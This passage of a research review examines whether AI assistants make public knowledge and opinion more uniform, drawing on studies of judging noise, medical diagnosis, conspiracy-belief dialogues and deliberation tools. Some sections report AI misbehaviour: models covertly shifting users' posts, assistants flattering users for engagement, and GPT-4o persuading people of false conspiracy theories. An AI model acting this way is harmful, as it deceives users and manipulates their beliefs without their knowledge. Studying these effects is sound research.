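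Models of cultural evolution suggest that it might also help if people can go back to learning for themselves. *Rogers' paradox* is the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off. Copying works well while most people learn for themselves. As more people copy, the information they share becomes out of date, until copiers do no better than learners and the population has gained nothing. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can also copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox persisted unless people could return to learning for themselves after a copied answer failed. The paper also describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which an AI becomes less useful as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its level before AI.

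For the boat restorer, this would mean using the assistant's diagnosis until the hull leaks again, then investigating it himself. He would still need enough skill to do that, and he would need to find out that the advice had failed, which is easier with a leak than with a choice of career.

### Sameness within fields and links between them

Ghafouri argues that AI could make each field more uniform and still increase variety overall. He compares AI to compost, which breaks down many materials into something new plants can use. He says AI turns specialists' knowledge into standard pieces that outsiders can understand and combine. The boat restorer might ask how museums preserve waterlogged wood and get an answer in terms he already knows, though he couldn't have understood a museum's own journal.

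An invented example shows when this could work. Suppose ten fields have ten ideas each. There are 4,500 ways to pair ideas from different fields, but people understand other fields so poorly that they can use only 5% of the pairs, or 225. If AI reduces each field to six ideas, 1,620 pairs remain. People would have more usable pairs than before if AI also let them use 20% of these, or 324, but fewer if they could use only 10%, or 162.

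Ghafouri argues that the benefit depends on people acting as *curators*, who question AI's answers and combine them in new ways instead of accepting the first reply. He admits that this is a difficulty, because the ease and fluency that make AI useful across fields also encourage people to accept its answers. His argument is theoretical. Hao and colleagues' finding that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics fits the first half of it, but doesn't show whether AI helps people combine ideas from distant fields.

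Even if AI does help, which ideas survive matters as much as how many. An idea that looks useless in boat-building may be the one a museum needs. If AI leaves it out because few boat-builders mention it, nobody can combine it with other ideas.

### Which parameters researchers have measured

These models show how individual gains could lead to a collective loss, but their results depend on quantities that researchers have measured only indirectly, if at all.

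| Quantity | What it decides | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people's errors after they use AI | Whether pooled judgements improve | How often AI models share wrong answers, which is not the same as how often their users do |
| How sharply effort falls when AI makes it less rewarding | Whether knowledge can reach a tipping point | Fewer public questions about programming since ChatGPT's release |
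| How much rare knowledge AI leaves out | How far public knowledge narrows | The variety of models' answers, which can recover when users change the prompt |
| The effort it takes to explain one's preferences | How many people accept the default | How often people accept suggestions in writing experiments |

The programming evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by R. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Given this comparison, ChatGPT probably caused much of the fall.

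But fewer public questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge. Programmers may have worked out the same things in private chats or on company websites, where researchers can't see them. Many of the missing questions may also have been routine ones already answered on the site. And the fall in questions doesn't show how much less people would contribute if AI became, say, 10% more accurate, which is closer to what the collapse model depends on.

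To measure that, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or companies that receive AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count each team's public contributions, such as shared documentation and published explanations, and record whether people contribute less or stop altogether. Kallel and El Louadi think stopping altogether would matter more to a collapse. They warn that such a study would measure only short-run changes in visible contributions, whereas collapse depends on how people behave after habits, training and professional rules have had years to adjust.

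## The case for giving everyone a more objective adviser

Defenders say that human judgement is often noisy, biased or unavailable, and that assistants are often more accurate or consistent. For their case to hold, people must also accept correction from assistants, and the gain must be larger than the loss of variety that can result when a group shares the same advice.

### How much human judges disagree

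In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected evidence that professionals disagree far more than they think. Executives at one insurance company guessed that two of their underwriters would differ by about 10% when pricing the same policy, but the typical difference was 55%. One underwriter might quote $9,500 and another $16,700, so the customer's price would depend on who handled the file.

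Judges disagree too. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. Only three cases got a unanimous decision on whether to imprison the defendant. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges' sentences for the same defendant differed by almost four years on average.

Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish noise from *bias*, the average error. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the two combine as follows:

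average squared error = bias² + noise²

Measured by average squared error, a consistent adviser can be more biased than a noisy one and still be more accurate. Suppose judges' sentences are one year too long on average, with noise of three years. Their average squared error is 1 + 9, or 10. A program that made every sentence exactly three years too long would score 9, so it would count as more accurate. But across a hundred defendants, its sentences would total 300 years too many, compared with a net 100 for the judges. Anyone who defends a program by citing its lower error should therefore also state the direction of its remaining errors.

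*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that a program could beat judges. They studied bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants go home or wait in jail until trial. The researchers trained a program on arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would fail to return to court. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the program rated the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

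The researchers couldn't see how jailed defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, so they used the fact that some judges release more people than others despite hearing similar cases. Among the people lenient judges had released, they identified those the program would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. In their simulations, the program could have cut missed court dates and other offences by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing offences. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

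These were simulations, and real judges may ignore a program. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the change led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits.

The New York program also differs from an AI assistant in that it made one kind of prediction, which its developers could compare with what defendants did. Developers tune assistants to give answers that raters prefer, and nobody records whether the nurse was right to keep her job. The bail study is therefore good evidence for programs trained and tested on outcomes, but weaker evidence for assistants that answer questions whose outcomes nobody tracks.

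Many people have no expert to consult. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that Americans on low incomes got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full access to essential health services in 2021. People already use assistants to help fill such gaps. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines conversations about political subjects, including taxes and state services, and finds that information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of what users ask for. Much of this is paperwork that public programmes require of citizens. Without an assistant, someone appealing against a refused benefit may have only a search engine to help them.

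### Whether assistants judge better

The evidence from medicine depends on who uses the assistant. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of its better diagnoses.

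Members of the public have a different problem, which is deciding what to tell the assistant. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to go for help. When given the full scenario themselves, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods. Some users left out important symptoms, and some didn't recognise the right suggestion when the model gave them several. The models were from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. Still, a model's exam score can greatly overstate how much it helps the people who use it.

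A trial in Nairobi avoided both problems. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that read clinicians' notes during a visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, and patients in the two groups did not report significantly different recoveries. But the trial is close to the situation defenders have in mind, in which a busy clinician with no specialist nearby gets a second opinion at almost no cost.

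The legal scholar Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that other researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case varied in whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he was a sympathetic figure. Sympathy influenced the human judges and precedent made little difference to them, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. A defender of AI can say that the model applied the law and the judges didn't. That makes GPT-4o the better judge only if the law ought to be the only thing that counts, and a judge who thinks that mercy belongs in a sentence would not count sympathy as an error.

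Assistants do worse when asked which side to choose. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen found that ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote. The researchers consider the chatbots unsuitable for advice about elections (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

### Whether people accept correction

Many psychologists doubted that facts could change beliefs that meet an emotional or social need. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain their evidence and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Someone who believed the American government had demolished the Twin Towers, on the grounds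 that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, might read that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed among people who talked with the model about something else. The fall was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. After a conversation of less than ten minutes, about a quarter of participants no longer thought their theory more likely true than false, though most still did.

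These results did not show why the conversations worked. The researchers had told participants that they would talk to a neutral AI, so people might have deferred to a source that seemed impartial. If so, the experiment would support the critics as much as the defenders. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and others that they were debating it. They also had the AI inform people without trying to persuade them, cut its replies by about half, replaced the conversation with a single personalised message, and changed how they measured belief. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect.

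Only one change made belief fall much less, which was when the AI still said that the theory was false and tried to persuade people, but gave no evidence or reasoning. The AI therefore needed to give reasons, but did not need to seem neutral. That counts against the idea that people follow a chatbot mainly because it is an AI, at least when it answers their own arguments. A 2025 experiment led by Esther Boissin supports this, since the conversations worked equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could be about as persuasive if they had the same evidence ready. Few do, because a believer can name any of hundreds of theories, and an expert on the moon landings may know nothing about vaccines.

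The method also works to some extent on theories about recent events, where less evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments on conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In the Kirk experiment, conversations with an AI increased trust in the official explanation of his death and worked somewhat better on people who started with a stronger belief in a conspiracy. They did not reduce support for political violence, but hardly anyone supported it to begin with.

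These participants had all agreed to join a study, and the researchers had told the AI to challenge them. A believer at home can ask an assistant for evidence that supports the theory, or avoid the subject. The experiments show that people can accept correction from an AI, but not how often they would receive it in everyday use.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 British adults. About 13% of eligible voters, or 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,858 people to learn about political issues by talking to an AI or by searching the internet. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. This held across several models,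 even when the researchers instructed a model to be persuasive or to agree with the user.

This result is awkward for critics who expected chatbots to leave voters believing falsehoods, but it gives defenders only modest support, because the assistants were no better than a search engine. Their advantage may be that they are easier to use. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that explains parties' positions liked being able to ask about difficult terms, and generally agreed that they understood the political landscape better. These gains were self-reported, though, and were largest among people who already liked AI.

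### An AI that drafts a common position

Many disputes have no correct answer, so an adviser can't settle them by correcting false beliefs, but it could still help people find something they all accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this, the *Habermas Machine*, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach legitimate agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions.

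To use the system, each member of a small group privately writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from all the opinions. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted. The members then write criticisms of the winning draft, which the system uses to revise it.

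Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and fairer. The mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus, so a professional might have done better. Groups were less divided after the process. The final statements also weighted the minority's criticisms more than in proportion to its size.

An earlier experiment, *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), gave AI a smaller role. People discussed divisive political subjects in pairs, and an assistant sometimes suggested another way to phrase a message before the writer sent it. The writer could send the suggestion, edit it or keep the original. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more willing to grant their opponents the right to be heard.

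Both systems show that an AI can help people agree without giving them its own opinion. But the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group whose members share a misconception can end up with a clear, fair statement of it. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't change who holds power. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to this kind of deliberation and too little to the lasting groups that organise people and influence what they do together. A café owner and a hardware shop owner might agree on a statement about closing the high street, but the council could still ignore it unless somebody campaigned.

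### Assistants as the opposite of social media

The broadest version of the defence concerns public opinion as a whole. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides communication technologies into two kinds. *Diverging* ones, such as the printing press and social media, give people access to more perspectives, so their beliefs grow further apart. *Converging* ones give most people the same picture of the world. His main example of a converging technology is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. According to research he quotes, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s were showing one of three network newscasts.

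Matthews thinks assistants are a converging technology. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok, the chatbot owned by Elon Musk's company, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, although many of those asking wanted to hear otherwise, and Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar replies. A social media feed selects different material for each user, whereas an assistant with little information about the user behaves in much the same way for everybody. Matthews sees the similarity between models, which worries critics, as a reason for hope.

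The philosopher Dan Williams made a related argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He thinks social media weakened experts and editors and strengthened popular ideas that elites had kept out, some of them false or hateful. He calls language models a "technocratising" force that returns some influence to experts. His main reason, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), is that companies hope to make enormous profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would make their products harder to sell and could get them sued.

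Williams also thinks assistants deliver expert opinion better than experts do, because they can answer a person's particular question, don't get tired of objections, and don't make people feel looked down on. Someone who would walk out of a lecture on vaccines may be willing to ask a chatbot the same question about them several times.

Williams traces the idea to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that the modern world was too large for citizens to know at first hand. Lippmann wanted "intelligence bureaus" in which trained staff would gather facts and explain them to officials and the public. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams sees the growth of civil services, science agencies and professional journalism after the Second World War as a partial version of this plan. He thinks companies seeking profit have now accidentally built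 a fuller version.

The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that a shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend a shoe, but the wearer "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches". Experts who consult only one another will not find out what problems people have. Dewey's reply applies fairly well to assistants when they answer a short question with standard advice, and less well when they first ask the user what is wrong.

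### What the survey evidence shows

The Financial Times journalist Burn-Murdoch tested the theory in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* by comparing chatbots' positions with tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that Grok pushed conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed them towards the centre-left. All four pushed people at either extreme towards the middle, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. The chatbots also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or vaccines causing autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the population as a whole.

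Critics attacked both the data and the interpretation. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post written from the left, says that the survey questions were chosen to highlight differences between Democrats and Republicans, so the "far left" of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If that is right, nudging people away from the left extreme would mean nudging them away from fairly ordinary opinions. The post adds that the middle of a distribution of opinions is not the same as the truth, whereas Burn-Murdoch writes of chatbots pushing people towards "objective reality".

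The analysis shows which way chatbots push users, but it can't show how far users' beliefs move or for how long. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on reading little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will be hard to bring about with or without AI. Williams partly agrees. According to Hvylya, he claims an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that changing immigration policy to suit voters would weaken right-wing populism much more than any change in how people get information. Another Hvylya article reports that he calls his argument "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own use of the models.

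### Markets, bureaucracies and print

Older institutions have also made people's knowledge and choices more uniform, so they give some guide to what a shared adviser might do. Farrell and colleagues compare large models with markets, elections and bureaucracies, all of which reduce a vast amount of detail to something people can use. One of their examples, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is prices. If the price of roof tiles doubles, a builder knows to use fewer, and doesn't need to know that a factory has burnt down. An election similarly reduces millions of opinions to a parliament.

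The detail that such a summary leaves out can matter. The anthropologist James Scott gave an example in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted timber they could count, so they replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation grew very well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil. Later generations grew badly because the undergrowth, insects and fungi that the foresters had regarded as clutter had been feeding the soil. A shared adviser could similarly bring large gains at first, which depend on knowledge people built up before they had it, and worse results later.

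Print encouraged both diversity and uniformity. Matthews treats it as a diverging technology because it let Protestants spread their ideas and let scholars lay contradictory texts side by side. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* emphasises how it made societies more uniform. Western Europe produced about 2.7 million books in the fourteenth century and 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500. Cheap books spread a London standard of English and weakened other varieties, and cheap paper records made it possible to run a modern state with uniform laws and taxes.

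When local spellings and words disappeared from print, a reader in York lost something but could now read what people in Exeter wrote. Print could standardise the language and still spread more arguments because no single publisher controlled what was printed. The Argument points out that AI differs in this respect. Users can get an assistant to argue for almost anything, but only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and their researchers move between the same firms.

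### When the experts are wrong together

If assistants return influence to experts, they also spread experts' mistakes. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Even in 1983, an assistant that relied on expert opinion would have told patients everywhere to relax and take antacids. The Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and met so much disbelief that Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and made himself ill. They won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

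Williams concedes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that assistants might reduce the variety of views in society. Matthews draws a similar worry from television news. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for supporting the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble. Nearly everyone watched the same news, and for a while it left out something true and important.

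Defenders can answer that most people who reject expert opinion don't adopt a theory that later wins a Nobel Prize. Williams compares assistants with the sources people would otherwise use, many of which are worse. A patient who distrusted doctors in 1983 was more likely to find a quack than Marshall. This is a fair reply about patients, but Marshall and Warren also needed colleagues willing to take an odd idea seriously. The danger is greater if researchers and funders rely on assistants that repeat the accepted view.

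Assistants could also make it easier to challenge an expert. The economist Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will weaken experts' authority. Page discusses Didier Raoult, a French scientist who confidently promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 and suggested that his standing was enough to dismiss criticism. Someone listening to him could ask an assistant what the trials found. On this view, AI helps expert knowledge while hurting individual experts who rely on their rank, so Page and Williams may both be right.

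### Who controls the adviser

Roper objects that people would be exchanging one set of gatekeepers for another, and that the new ones would have even less interest in challenging the powerful than newspaper owners have. Defenders reply that the owners of AI companies find it hard to give a model their own politics. Last year Musk's company instructed Grok to be less politically correct. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to reverse many of the changes. According to The Argument, later versions still leaned left on social questions.

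A narrower attempt can succeed where that crude one failed. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a test of the "Explain this post" button on X, for which Grok writes a short commentary. Grok's commentaries were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions to the model one by one and traced the imbalance to a single line telling it to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The line doesn't mention abortion, so a user who read it would not have predicted the result, and perhaps X's engineers didn't either.

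Advertising revenue could change the adviser more slowly. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the psychologists Brady and Finkel question Williams's commercial argument. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people on the product, and people stay longer with an assistant that flatters them. Brady and Finkel note that the chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs had instructions to disagree, whereas a company that depended on users' attention would want its chatbot to agree with them.

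Matthews admits that flattery worries him more than anything else in his argument. He hopes that the cost of compensating people harmed by flattery will discourage companies from building assistants that flatter. Whether it does may depend on the product. A law firm that pays for an assistant wants to know when its argument is weak, but a free user who gets bored can leave, which gives the company a reason to flatter them. If so, the people with the least access to other advice could end up with the most agreeable assistant.

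### Whether the agreement is real

People can appear to agree without having changed their minds. The Oxford researchers also asked models from several companies to improve posts on contested subjects while keeping the meaning. The models still shifted the posts, mostly in the same directions, in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. It would be hard to describe all of these positions as expert consensus. In simulations using data from real social networks, small shifts in individual posts gradually moved opinion across the whole network.

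In that situation, an atheist might see her friends' posts becoming warmer towards religion and conclude that they had changed their minds, when they had only pressed a button to tidy their grammar. Lippmann himself wrote of the "manufacture of consent". From Arse to Elbow makes a similar charge against the whole hopeful argument, describing it as a way to hide opinions outside the political centre while the underlying disagreements remain.

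The defence against this charge is strongest where people could see the reasons and reject them. Participants in Costello's experiments knew what the AI was arguing, and those in the Habermas Machine's groups could criticise a draft before anyone adopted it. When an editing tool changes someone's post without telling them, they have no chance to see the reasons or reject the change.

### Persuasion without truth

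In the conspiracy experiments, AI argued for the truth. But in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. Three experiments with versions of GPT-4o gave the following changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

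| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Ordinary version | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

In the first two experiments, the AI spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them. Participants thought the AI arguing for the theory gave better arguments and more new information than the one arguing against it, and they considered it no more biased. Someone who judged the two by how objective they seemed could not have told which one was misleading.

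The defenders' best reply is the result in the last row, where a single instruction to be accurate removed about two-thirds of the harmful effect and left most of the useful one. When the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, 22.8% of its claims were plainly false in the ordinary version and 5.9% with the instruction. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. When the AI afterwards told people that it had misled them and corrected its claims, their belief fell below where it had started. The 4.6-point rise in belief that remained with the instruction is harder to remove, because the AI achieved it mostly by selecting claims that passed the fact-check.

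In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. They found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An assistant's power to correct people is therefore a benefit only while whoever controls it wants it to be accurate, and users can't tell whether that is so from how convincing it is.

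### Where variation between judges is a mistake

Whether the gain exceeds the loss of variety depends on whether disagreement between competent people about the same case is a sign of error or is worth keeping. Even Kahneman and his co-authors don't want all film critics to give a film the same review.

Drug doses are the defenders' clearest example. If two doctors prescribe different amounts of the same antibiotic for the same child, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and the child doesn't benefit from the difference. An assistant that gave every clinic in the world the same correct dose would do a great deal of good. Researchers still need to vary doses to test whether a lower one works as well, but a trial does this better than doctors who happen to disagree.

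Two people who committed the same crime in the same circumstances shouldn't serve different terms because they drew different judges. The United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines in 1987, and the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from about 17% to 11%. But the guidelines also treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. Every court applied the same ratio, so the sentences were consistent, but many of the judges who imposed them thought they were unjust. Congress did not reduce the ratio until 2010. A shared adviser would carry the same risk. Judges who used one would need to be able to depart from its advice and publish their reasons, so that their disagreement could serve as evidence against the rule.

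If two managers in the same company score the same interview very differently, the company is hiring partly by luck, and an assistant could help them apply the same standard. Variation between companies, however, protects applicants such as a welder with an unusual CV, because one company may hire someone another rejects. A company could use an assistant to apply its own criteria consistently without buying them from the supplier that all its competitors use.

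Policy advice mixes questions of fact, such as whether closing a high street to cars reduces sales, with questions about what people want, such as whether quieter streets are worth some lost sales. If advisers' sales forecasts vary widely, most of them are wrong, so an assistant that gave every council the same forecast might help them all. Even so, a council that averages several forecasts does better if their errors are independent. The sociologist Grundmann argues in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* that scientists often can't say what to do, because their facts "do not imply specific actions". An assistant that gave every council the same recommendation would be deciding how much peace and quiet is worth to towns it knows nothing about.

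Fiction, by contrast, benefits from variety. If a hundred novelists write about a man who leaves a safe job to restore boats, readers want a hundred different men. Making the men more alike wouldn't make them more accurate, because there is no correct version, and each book would be worth less. The novelists may still want to know how an old hull leaks and what it costs to repair one, and it does no harm if they all get the same answers to those questions.
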